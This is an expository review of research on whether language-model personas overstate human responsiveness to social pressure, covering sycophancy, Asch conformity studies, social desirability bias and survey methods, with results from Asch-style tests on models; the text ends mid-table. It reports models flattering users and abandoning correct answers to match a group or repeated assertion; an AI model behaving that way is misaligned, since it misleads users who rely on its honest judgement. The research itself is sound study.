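# Do simulated users overstate responsiveness to social pressure? Sycophancy and social desirability in language-model personas

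## Simulated users, sycophancy, conformity and social desirability

A simulated user is a language model that answers questions or converses as a particular person or kind of person would. Social scientists, pollsters, marketers and AI developers use simulated users in place of human participants, mostly because they are fast and cheap. How trustworthy their answers are depends on the subject. Social pressure is a difficult subject because people do not reliably report how they behave under it.

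Suppose a researcher instructs a model to answer as a 34-year-old nurse who supports a new local tax, and asks whether she would change her mind if her close friends all turned out to oppose it. The model answers, "Yes, probably." The researcher then asks a few hundred real nurses who support the tax, and most of them answer no. The data fit two explanations equally well: the model is too pliable, or the nurses would in fact shift towards their friends' view but either don't know this or don't want to admit it.

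*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compared how closely changes in models' and human participants' answers followed other people's opinions. The link was stronger for the models in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of those 11. The paper concludes that the models conform more than people do. That may well be right, but the human participants gave their answers to researchers, and people have reasons to look steadfast, so their answers could understate how much they conform.

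### How a persona study works

The researcher starts with a persona, a description of the person the model should play. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe two common forms. A short persona lists background characteristics such as age, gender and education. A long one contains an archive of a real person's earlier survey answers and interview transcripts, and the result is called a "digital twin". The researcher then adds whatever a human participant would see, such as a survey question, an experimental scenario or the opening of a conversation, and the model generates an answer. Because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution, the same prompt can yield different answers, so researchers run it repeatedly, or run many personas, and treat the answers as a sample.

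Silicon sampling means doing this for a whole population. The term dates from a 2023 study of American political opinion with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers faced a problem of proportions: internet text does not come from a representative cross-section of voters, so a model's default answers don't either. They took the backgrounds of real participants in national election surveys, turned each into a short first-person backstory, and generated one "silicon subject" per participant. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the estimate is

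P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

Silicon sampling takes the mix of people, P(B), from a human survey and the way each kind of person answers, P(V | B), from the model. Because it corrects only the mix, even a perfectly representative set of personas will be too easy to sway if the model makes every kind of person too easy to sway.

Researchers compare simulated responses with human data in different ways. Some check whether an experimental effect has the same direction in both groups, others whether it has the same size, and others whether the model predicts individuals. In one study that Hullman and colleagues review, digital twins of about 1,000 people reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This is a demanding test of whether the twins match what people tell surveys, but it doesn't test whether people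 answer truthfully. Researchers often trust a model in a setting with no human data because it matched people in a similar setting. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a match cannot rule out systematic bias in the new setting. They see less danger in using simulations to choose which studies to run on people.

Cost explains much of the demand for simulated respondents. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. The polling analyst Morris reports that start-ups such as Aaru now sell what they call "AI polls", and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes simulated focus groups for political campaigns. The consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested synthetic shoppers against 57 surveys with 9,300 human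 respondents. They reported about 90% of human survey reliability, but *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the benchmark was stated willingness to buy, not purchases. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that in Pew Research Center's own test, digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

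AI developers also use simulated users to test or train assistants over thousands of conversations. Overly accommodating simulated users would distort survey estimates, and they would also lead developers to tune their products to customers who rarely object.

### Three kinds of accommodation

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising someone more than the facts or the speaker's own position warrant. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one user asks a model to confirm that a restaurant is a better choice than a movie, and another asks it to confirm the reverse. The model tends to agree with both.

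Researchers apply the words "beyond what is warranted" differently. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the context gives reason to disagree, so confirming a correct claim does not count. *ELEPHANT* (2025) is broader and measures excessive protection of the user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to keep up in an interaction, even where no correct answer exists. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, use active affirmation of the user's views as their criterion. Two published sycophancy rates may therefore describe rather different behaviour. For a simulated user, the standard is what the person in the persona would have said. If the nurse really would yield to her friends, a model that answers "yes"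 in her name is accurate.

Conformity is a change in a person's answers or behaviour caused by what other people say or do. Psychologists distinguish informational from normative influence, though both can produce the same behaviour. For example, a new employee might start wearing a tie every day because everyone else in the office does. The influence is informational if he thinks his colleagues may know better than he does and concludes from their ties that clients expect them. If he wears the tie to be accepted, perhaps to avoid remarks at lunch, the influence is normative.

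Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that look good by prevailing standards instead of accurate ones. The standard example is a citizen who didn't vote but tells a pollster that she did. She changed only her description of her behaviour, whereas the new employee changed the behaviour itself. He may well deny that he was following others, because where people admire independence, "I just like ties" sounds better than the truth. Where following others counts as public spirit, the same bias could lead people to overstate how much a neighbour's example influenced them.

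The audience differs too. The citizen is managing her image before the pollster, or before herself. The employee may be pleasing his colleagues, or nobody if he only wanted information. A sycophantic model favours whoever is on the other side of the exchange. In a simulation, that could be a character in the scenario, such as a disapproving friend, a salesman or an assistant giving advice. It could also be the researcher who wrote the prompt, whose hypothesis may be easy to guess from it. A "yes, I would change my mind" could be meant to please either one. Most sycophancy research does not help here because, as *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) observes, it examines the model after a user disagrees, whereas a simulation study has to examine the user after the model disagrees.

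Anthis and colleagues call sycophancy in models analogous to social desirability bias in people. The analogy holds in that both involve giving answers that please. It fails when we try to compare claims with behavior, because voting records can show whether a person voted, but a persona that claims to recycle has no behavior to check.

### Level and sensitivity

"Too responsive to social pressure" can mean that a behaviour occurs too often overall (its level) or that it changes too much when the pressure changes (its sensitivity). In a hypothetical experiment, half the participants receive a plain request to sign a petition, and the other half also learn that most of their friends have signed.

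| | Sign after plain request | Sign after hearing about friends | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10 points |
| Simulator A | 50% | 60% | 55% | 10 points |
| Simulator B | 10% | 40% | 25% | 30 points |

Simulator A signs far too often, but the friends have the same effect on it as on people. Simulator B has the right average signing rate but triples the friends' effect. A researcher who looked only at overall signing rates would choose B, which is the wrong simulator for a study of social pressure.

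The last column gives the treatment effect, which is the average outcome among those who received the pressure minus the average among those who did not. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* cites Li and Ji (2026), who argue for judging simulations by such effects, and it is hard to see a good alternative for questions about pressure. A generally agreeable model does not necessarily show a larger effect. If a model signs 95% of petitions without pressure, pressure can raise that rate by at most five percentage points, so a very sycophantic simulator can make social pressure look weak. Human misreporting can also affect the comparison. If people understate their willingness by the same amount in both groups, the treatment effect does not change, but if those under pressure understate it more, the measured effect shrinks.

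### Why an assistant may stay agreeable in someone else's role

Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly written by people. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better and train the model to favour the preferred kind.

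The classic explanation of sycophancy is that models learn it from human preference judgements. Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that dialogue models echo users' stated views, and in 2023 Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between responses. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), matching the user's beliefs made a response about 6% more likely to be chosen.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a tilt could grow. In an idealised form of preference training, the new probability of a response y to a prompt x is proportional to

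π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π_base is the model before this step, r is the reward learned from human comparisons, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Responses with higher reward gain probability at the expense of the rest. So if a user holds a false belief and the responses that endorse it earn more reward on average than those that correct it, even a gentle push makes endorsement more common. To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned more on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On the others the same mechanism should favour correction, and when the researchers selected responses by reward, behaviour moved in the predicted direction in both groups.

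In a later study, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) trace most sycophancy to stages before preference training. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three openly documented models at each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Instruction tuning had larger but mixed effects. It raised scores for flattering advice by 27 to 35 points and increased agreement with users' opinions, but it made models less likely to drop a correct answer under pushback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise find only a weak preference for validating responses in three human datasets. These findings are compatible with the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, since a push towards agreement on a third of prompts and away from it on the rest can leave the average nearly unchanged. They do suggest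 that human raters are unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy.

All of these studies concern the assistant speaking as itself, but post-training might explain why the habit would survive a change of role. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a model trained only on text prediction as a mixture of many possible speakers, with the context determining which one speaks. Post-training rewards a single consistent voice, so the context then has much less influence over who is speaking. In one of their tests, the model played a traveller with private preferences in a conversation that opened with a greeting. The human had simply returned the greeting, but the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating, much as an assistant would lay out a task. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025)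 similarly found that models already trained as assistants are harder to retrain as simulated users.

Kang and colleagues go further and claim that sycophancy is a direct consequence of post-training, absent from models without it. Measurements by Yang and colleagues are evidence against this. Before any post-training, their three models already sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time and abandoned correct answers under pushback in 59 to 78% of cases. Kang and colleagues tested wording, the order of conversational moves and variety, but not agreement. Simulating people with a model that has had no post-training probably gives more lifelike talk, but not necessarily more lifelike resistance to pressure.

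### What one comparison leaves open

Suppose, using invented numbers for the nurse example, that 60% of the personas and 20% of the real nurses say they would change their minds if their friends objected. If 20% of nurses actually do so, the personas' answers overstate the effect and the nurses' answers are accurate. If 60% do, the personas' answers are accurate and the nurses' are too low. If 40% do, both are off by 20 points. The gap between the answers is 40 points in every case, so it can't show which answers are wrong without a measure of how many nurses actually change their minds.

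Agreement between the two sets of answers would not settle the question either. Models learn from what people write, and Kang and colleagues stress that such text contains no direct record of what its writers did, only of what they said they did or meant to do. A model could therefore reproduce the nurses' "no" faithfully, along with the flattering self-image behind it. Anthis and colleagues note that the human data researchers use to improve simulations typically suffer from social desirability bias too. To tell whether personas overstate responsiveness to pressure or self-reports understate it, researchers need either a record of what people did after their friends objected, or an experiment that varies the pressure or the audience for the answer and measures what changes.

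## How people respond to social pressure and what they admit

Researchers were studying how people respond to social pressure, and what they admit about it, decades before anyone simulated a survey respondent. They have randomly varied the pressure, used electricity meters and voter files to check behaviour, and sometimes asked the same people what had influenced them. Some of the resulting benchmarks are less reliable than they appear.

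### Asch's line judgements

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports an experiment in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one with a single line and the other with three. Each student said aloud which of the three lines matched the single one. One line matched exactly, and the other two were off by at least three quarters of an inch. All but one of the students were working for the experimenter. The remaining student sat near the end of the row, so he heard almost everyone else answer before he did. On 12 of the 18 rounds, called "critical trials", the others all named the same wrong line.

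In Asch's line-judgment task, people who judge the lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the rest of the group gave a wrong answer aloud, 123 students also answered wrongly on 36.8% of trials. Researchers have since run the task on language models and now use this figure as a benchmark for them too.

Individual students varied widely around Asch's average error rate. *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch's fuller account of 1956, reports that 29 of the 123 students never erred, 6 erred on all 12 critical trials, and the median was 3 errors. A simulation in which every persona erred four or five times would reproduce the average almost exactly, but only about one student in ten made four or five errors.

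In the same data, all but 6 students, or 95%, defied the majority at least once. According to The Psychologist, Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 16 mentioned the three quarters of students who yielded at least once, while none mentioned the 95%. The text that language models learn from may well have the same slant toward conformity.

Asch also varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), but two raised errors to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Larger majorities, of up to 15, raised errors little further. One ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual rate. Errors fell to 9% even when the lone dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's.

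Privacy had a large effect too. In one variation, 14 students arrived "late", and the experimenter had them write their answers while the others spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the public rate. These students heard the same wrong answers as those who responded publicly, so most of the original effect seems to have come from having to contradict the group openly, which points to normative influence. The remaining errors are harder to classify because all but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers, so they may still have felt watched.

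In interviews afterwards, some students who had yielded said they had decided the group was right and they were wrong. Others had gone along to accommodate the researcher, so as "not to spoil your results".

Asch reports that all the yielding students underestimated how often they had conformed, though the 1955 article gives no figures for this. Students who had an ally liked him but denied that he had made them independent. Both mistakes made the students seem more self-reliant than they were. Nearly all participants agreed that independence was preferable to conformity, so they had a reason to see themselves as independent.

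### How well the result has held up

In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 line-judgement experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people more often put their group's goals before their own. They estimated a margin of error of ten percentage points either way for one of Asch's early results, so even an exact repetition could produce a quite different result.

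*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an average error rate of 25% across the 44 strict replications that Bond and Smith covered. Franzen and Mader ran their own replication in Bern, with five confederates per group, and analysed the answers of 202 participants. Participants who earned nothing for accuracy erred on 33% of critical trials, while those who received one Swiss franc per correct answer erred on 25%. A simulated user that gives way on a quarter or a third of trials is therefore within the human range.

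The same participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the confederates' answers. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said yes if the confederates had said yes, and 29% did if the confederates had said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and find it strikingly close to the line result, but the two numbers measure different things. The line task compares participants pressured in one direction with people who judge alone and make almost no mistakes, whereas the political task compares participants pressured towards "yes" with participants pressured towards "no", and nobody answered alone. If the pressure was equally strong in both directions, it moved about 19% of participants each way.

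Franzen and Mader also tested which traits predict conformity. Intelligence, self-esteem and need for social approval predicted little, and of the Big Five personality traits, only openness was associated with less conformity. They used short questionnaires, so they may have missed real differences. If the finding holds, adding detail to a persona will not much help a model predict who conforms.

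### Saving energy because the neighbours do

Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, studied social influence on an everyday behaviour, saving energy at home. They first interviewed 810 Californians by telephone. Respondents rated four reasons for saving energy from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (extremely important). They also said how often they tried to save energy, how much good they thought it did, and how often they thought their neighbours tried. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between each belief and the respondent's own reported effort, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

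| Reason | Average importance | Correlation of matching belief with own effort |
|---|---|---|
| It protects the environment | 3.41 | 0.06 |
| It benefits society | 3.17 | 0.23 |
| It saves money | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| Other people are doing it | 2.93 | 0.45 |

Respondents ranked their neighbours' behaviour last in importance, although it best predicted what they said they did themselves. They still rated it 2.93 on average, close to "very important", so they weren't quite denying its influence. The correlation could also arise because people who save energy assume that others do too.

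To rule this out, Nolan and colleagues ran an experiment in San Marcos, California. They hung messages suggesting ways to save electricity, such as using fans instead of air conditioning, on the doors of 981 households. Some households received only the suggestion. Others also received a randomly chosen reason: the environment, society, their own savings, or the fact that most of their neighbours already did it. Afterwards, interviewers asked residents how much the messages had motivated them, and the researchers read the electricity meters.

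Over the first month, households that had read about their neighbours used an average of 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, about 8% less than the 14.17 for the other groups combined, after adjusting for earlier consumption. Yet residents gave the neighbour message the lowest motivation score of the five, 1.76 out of 4. This was significantly lower than the score for the environmental message, but not significantly lower than the scores for the money message or the bare suggestion. The most cautious interpretation is that residents didn't notice that the neighbour message had worked better on them.

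The experiment is valuable because it recorded both what people did and why they said they did it, but its sample is small. Only 46 households that received the neighbour message had usable meter data. The analysis excluded households where no one remembered reading the messages, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in the second month.

Nolan and colleagues call the effect normative because the message described what is normal in the neighbourhood. The label fits less well in the narrower sense of following others to be accepted, because neighbours can't usually see whether someone has switched off the air conditioning at night. A resident may have concluded that fans were good enough if 77% of the town often got by with them, which would be informational influence.

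### Voting when the neighbours will know

*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) used Michigan's public records of who voted both to apply social pressure and to measure its effect. Before the August 2006 primary, the study randomly assigned 180,002 households to receive one of four letters or nothing. Each letter went to about 20,000 households and urged them to do their civic duty and vote. Three of the letters also told recipients that their voting was being observed in some way.

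| Letter | Who would know whether the recipient voted | Turnout | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | Letter mentions nobody | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Hawthorne | Researchers, who promised not to reveal it | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Self | Others in the household | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Neighbors | The household and the neighbours | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

The Neighbors letter listed who on the street had voted in earlier elections and announced that an updated list would follow after the primary. All four letters appealed to duty, so the 6.3-point difference between the first and last is roughly what exposure added. The influence here is clearly normative, since the letters that worked best let other people find out whether the recipient had voted.

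Pressure seems to have had much the same underlying effect on habitual voters and on people who rarely voted. Many recipients of the Neighbors letter were annoyed enough to telephone and demand removal from the mailing list. According to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, households that received the letter were still more likely to vote in three later elections, though not in the presidential election of November 2008.

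The 8.1-point effect in Michigan is larger than the usual human response to such letters. *Mobilization Effects Using Mail* puts the average effect of social-pressure mailings at 2.85 points and the Michigan result at the high end, with effects that vary by sample, political context and type of pressure. The Michigan sample contained only people who had voted in the 2004 general election, and most of them would otherwise have stayed at home for the quiet primary. A simulation in which a generic shaming letter adds three points would be close to the average experiment, though well below the Michigan result.

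### Misreporting in two directions

Asch's students understated how much they had conformed. By contrast, Gerber and colleagues note that decades of survey research show people exaggerating how often they have voted. Social desirability bias could explain both errors. Someone who voted only because of the Neighbors letter might truthfully report voting but deny that the letter was the reason.

Over-reporting can also distort the measured effect of pressure, even when non-voters lie at the same rate with and without it. Suppose true turnout is 30% without a letter and 38% with one, and 40% of non-voters in both groups falsely claim to have voted. Without a letter, 58% of people report voting (30% truthfully, plus 40% of the remaining 70%). With a letter, 62.8% do. A survey would show an effect of 4.8 points when the true effect is 8. In general, if the same share *m* of non-voters lies in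 both groups, the reported effect is the true effect multiplied by (1 − *m*).

If the letter also makes non-voters more ashamed, 50% of them might lie instead of 40%. Reported turnout with a letter would then rise to 69%, and the survey would find an effect of 11 points, which is too large. So survey answers about voting can make people look either less or more sensitive to pressure than they are.

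### Tools for detecting misreporting

Anonymity is the simplest tool. A researcher can randomly assign respondents to answer an interviewer or fill in an unsigned form. The difference between the two groups' answers estimates how much the audience matters. This works only if respondents believe their answers are anonymous, and they may not. Asch's students, for example, expected the experimenter to check their written answers. An unsigned form also doesn't help when people want to look good to themselves.

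A list experiment gives respondents a better reason to feel safe, because they never answer the sensitive question on its own. Suppose 500 people see four harmless statements: I own a bicycle, I drink coffee every day, I have been to Canada, I have a library card. Another 500 see the same four plus a fifth: I have changed a political opinion because my friends disagreed with me. Everyone reports only how many statements are true, not which ones. If the average is 2.10 in the first group and 2.45 in the second, then

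2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35,

and the estimate is that 35% of people have changed an opinion for this reason. Chance decided who saw which list, so bicycles and coffee should cancel out. If only 20% of a separate sample say yes to a direct question, the remaining 15 points are an estimate of how many people hide it. Researchers have put such lists to language models too.

List experiments are less precise than direct questions. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, which is plausible for a list of this length, the 95% confidence interval around the 35% estimate runs from about 23% to 47%. If 1,000 people answer a direct question and 20% say yes, the margin of error is only plus or minus 2.5 points. The list experiment would need about 25,000 people to match that. With a small list experiment, researchers therefore often can't tell whether anyone is hiding anything.

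The method also fails to protect the privacy of a person for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals the sensitive one. That person may say "four" instead, which lowers the estimate. Careless answers can raise it. Suppose one respondent in ten picks a number at random. Random picks average 2 on the four-item list (from 0 to 4) and 2.5 on the five-item list (from 0 to 5), so careless respondents alone create a difference of 0.5, equivalent to a rate of 50%. A behaviour with a true rate of 5% would then appear to have a rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. A researcher who assumes that higher figures are more honest would mistake this error for greater honesty.

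Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides each person's answer behind a game of chance. In a common version, the respondent rolls a die that nobody else can see. On a 1 he must say "yes", on a 6 he must say "no", and on anything else he answers truthfully. A "yes" then proves nothing about him, but the researcher knows the odds. If *p* is the true rate,

share saying yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*.

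When 40% say yes, *p* comes out at 35%.

The method depends on people following odd instructions even when doing so makes them look bad. Some innocent respondents will refuse to say "yes" when the die roll requires it. If the true rate is 2% and half of those who roll a 1 say "no" instead, about 9.7% of the sample says yes and the formula gives a rate of minus 10.5%. A negative rate is clearly wrong, but with a more common behaviour, the same disobedience would produce an estimate that is too low but looks reasonable.

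Official records don't depend on what respondents say, but they contain errors. Before their experiment, Gerber and colleagues had to correct missing voting histories, misspelt names and duplicate entries in the Michigan voter file, and they removed voters whose entries they couldn't fix. A survey researcher who can't find an honest voter in such a file will wrongly count that voter as having lied. Electricity meters record how much power a household used, but not who in it switched on the air conditioning.

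None of these tools can reveal a motive that people don't know they have. Nolan and colleagues build on the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour with theories shared by everyone around them, which an outside observer could offer just as well. A resident who wrongly believes he saved electricity for the planet will give the same answer on an anonymous form as to an interviewer.

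No record shows what a person would have done without the pressure, but a randomised experiment can show this for a group. In Michigan, 37.8% of people who got the Neighbors letter voted, and about 29.7% would have voted anyway, so the letter caused at least 8.1 of every 37.8 votes, or about a fifth. If a pollster had asked those voters whether they would have stayed at home without the letter, at least a fifth should have said yes. A much smaller share would be evidence that people under-report their response to pressure, even though nobody could tell which voters were wrong.

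## The Asch line-judgement test run on language models

Asch's experiment is an obvious test of whether language models conform to a group, because the right answer is clear and people's error rate is well known (a quarter to a little over a third of critical trials). Researchers have run versions of it on dozens of models, with results ranging from no conformity to almost complete conformity, sometimes in the same model.

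Most of these tests use a bare model, meaning that the prompt presents the model as a study participant but gives it no persona. A few add a persona, and only those test a simulated user. Results from bare models are still useful background, because a persona is added on top of the model's existing tendencies.

### From a classroom to a prompt

To run the Asch test on a language model, the researcher writes the other participants into the prompt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) uses a typical layout. The prompt introduces a study of line lengths and shows a standard line and three comparison lines, A, B and C, as rows of equals signs. It then lists the answers of seven earlier participants, who have all chosen, say, C, and asks for the model's own answer. The participants exist only as text, so no other model is running and nobody reacts to the model's answer.

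Beforehand, the model answers the same question alone in a separate conversation, and the researchers discard the questions it gets wrong. They then calculate

conformity rate = answers matching the majority's wrong choice ÷ all usable answers,

counting only questions that the model got right alone. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right alone and switches to the majority's letter on 12 of them, its rate is 15%.

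Asch didn't need this filter, but models make mistakes even without pressure, and the filter only partly solves the problem. A model that can't compare the lines will still be right a third of the time by guessing among the three options. In Soffer and colleagues' line task, the smallest models (up to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) were right 48% of the time when answering alone. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell, they solved only 22% of the questions, and more than half of their correct answers were luck. Dropping a lucky guess because seven others disagree is quite different from what Asch's students did. The problem nearly disappears for models with at least 27 billion parameters, which were right 96% of the time when answering alone.

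### Naming the experiment

Asch's experiment is famous, so the text that models learn from contains many descriptions of it, including the results. A model that repeats the group's wrong answer may be responding to the group, or it may be playing the part of an Asch subject. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate the two. Five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn, and Bose varied three other things:

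- **The name.** Half the prompts told the model that it was in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The other half presented the same task as a routine group exercise.
- **The material.** The model compared either lines, as in the textbooks, or strings of invented symbols that are unlikely to appear in any account of Asch.
- **The persona.** Some prompts had none. Others began with one sentence describing someone who is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", or someone sceptical who is comfortable disagreeing.

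The table shows how often three openly available models gave the group's wrong answer, with about 120 trials behind each figure.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, unnamed, no persona | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Symbols, unnamed, no persona | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Lines, named, no persona | 0% | 0.4% | 83.3% |
| Symbols, named, no persona | 0.8% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Lines, named, agreeable persona | 10.0% | 46.2% | 96.7% |
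| Symbols, named, agreeable persona | 2.2% | 3.8% | 85.8% |

Without the name or a persona, the models almost never followed the group. With the name, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the group on 83.3% of trials. It gave the correct length in its written answers but still chose the group's line, so it had not misread the lines.

This rate is more than twice the human one. A model that had memorised Asch's average would presumably produce something closer to 37%. gpt-oss-120B's answers look more like the textbook story, in which the subject yields. The named prompt also has no obvious human equivalent, because anyone who learns that she is in Asch's experiment knows that the others are acting.

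Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, conformed only when the prompt contained both the name and the agreeable persona. Its conformity rate there was 46.2%, close enough to the human range that a researcher might report a successful replication. But the rate fell to 3.8% on the invented symbols, as one would expect if the model were recalling a particular experiment about lines. The symbols were somewhat harder for the Llama models, which made up to 10% errors on them alone, but that can't account for the 42-point fall.

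Recall of the line experiment explains less of gpt-oss-120B's conformity. On the symbols, the model kept about half of its conformity without a persona and nearly all with the agreeable persona. It may have learned how conformity experiments are supposed to turn out, or it may have taken the word "conformity" in the prompt as an instruction. Bose proposes testing this by mislabelling the task, for example as a study of some other bias, but has not yet done so.

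### Conformity without the name

Three other studies find conformity even though their prompts never mention Asch.

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the line task and eight sets of science questions and logic puzzles. On average, the models adopted the group's wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. When they were prompted to reason before answering, the rate fell to 6.7%. Both rates are well below the human rate.

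Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested 12 vision-language models on real images. The model saw a reference line between two others and had to choose which of the two matched it. Other versions used coloured squares or boxes of dots. The researchers kept only images for which the model, judging alone, gave the right answer a probability of 1. They then showed the model as many as ten wrong answers from other participants. In some models, the probability of the wrong answer rose almost to 1, even on the colour task, the easiest of the three.

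Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used ten sentences with a missing word, reasoning that filling in a blank is as natural for a language model as judging a line is for a person. One sentence was "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ____." Each model first filled in each blank 100 times. The researchers then offered pairs of words in a multiple-choice question, which they asked both on its own and after invented participants had all chosen the word that the model chose less often.

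With ten participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often than before if they sometimes wrote that word themselves. The shift ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 30 points if the models had never written the word but it kept roughly the same meaning, and zero if the word changed the meaning of the sentence.

### Why the results conflict

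The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% in Bose's unnamed line test but more than 32% on the line task used by Soffer and colleagues. They report that five models exceeded 32%, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Llama 3.1 8B must be one of the five, because they tested only five models that small and it was among them.

The difference most likely comes from how the prompts present the lines. One of the answers that Bose quotes refers to a line of "15 units", which suggests that the prompt gave the lengths as numbers. Comparing two numbers is trivial for a language model, whereas comparing rows of equals signs is hard for a small one. So the two studies probably disagree less than their numbers suggest, because Llama 3.1 8B keeps its answer when the answer is obvious and often gives it up when it is not.

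Difficulty also affects conformity in the other studies. Each model that Soffer and colleagues tested tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. When Bellina and colleagues made the colours more alike, conformity in the model they examined most closely rose almost in step with the similarity. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study, the closest equivalents to Asch's obviously wrong lines are the words that change a sentence's meaning, and none of the six models moved noticeably towards them. Where the models did move, the group's word was often a good one, so choosing it was more like accepting a colleague's suggestion than denying what one can see.

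Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe shifts towards words that a model never wrote on its own as closer to normative influence. That label is doubtful, because if the models were following the group for the sake of agreement, they should at least occasionally have followed it to a word that made no sense.

Difficulty doesn't explain all of the conformity, since some of the models Bellina and colleagues tested were certain of an easy answer and still abandoned it. The answer format may have contributed, because the models had only two options and had to reply with a single letter. A single-letter reply leaves no room for reasoning, which Soffer and colleagues found halves conformity. But nobody has run the same images with and without reasoning, so this explanation remains a guess.

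None of these researchers gave their own version of the task to people, so the comparison with humans rests on Asch's lines, where the answer is obvious. Most bare models conform less than people do on obvious questions. There is no human figure for closer calls, such as the choice between two good words.

### Group size, allies and group membership

Models often react differently from people as the number of opponents increases. Among Asch's students, conformity levelled off at about three opponents. In Bellina and colleagues' study, only a few of the larger models levelled off at three or four, while most kept conforming more as the group grew. The frontier models in the word task levelled off at about five.

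Models and people differ more in how they respond to an ally. A single ally who gave the right answer sharply reduced errors among Asch's students. In Soffer and colleagues' study, one such ally among seven participants barely changed the models' average conformity (13.3% without the ally and 14.1% with one). Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with an ally, but most of the smaller ones stopped conforming only as the correct answers approached a majority. Bellina and colleagues, by contrast, found that even 20% correct answers reduced conformity markedly, so this result may depend on the task.

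Soffer and colleagues also told models which group the other participants belonged to. They compared their results with a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, in which people conformed on 32% of trials when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to another. The rates for models were 13.3%, 16.7% and 7.6%. Both people and models conformed most with their own group and least with another, but compared with no mention of groups, sharing a group with the majority added 26 points in people and about 3 in models. A persona study of how partisans respond to their own party's majority, for example, could therefore understate social influence.

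### The same wrong answer with no speaker

All of these prompts both report that other people disagree and repeat a wrong answer several times. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated the two by removing any mention of other people.

Hu and Qu gave six small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) questions from seven collections of knowledge and reasoning problems. After the model's first answer, they inserted a short block of text and asked again. In the main test, the block stated a wrong answer six times. For that answer they used the wrong option that the model had rated most likely, and they varied only who appeared to be asserting it.

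| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
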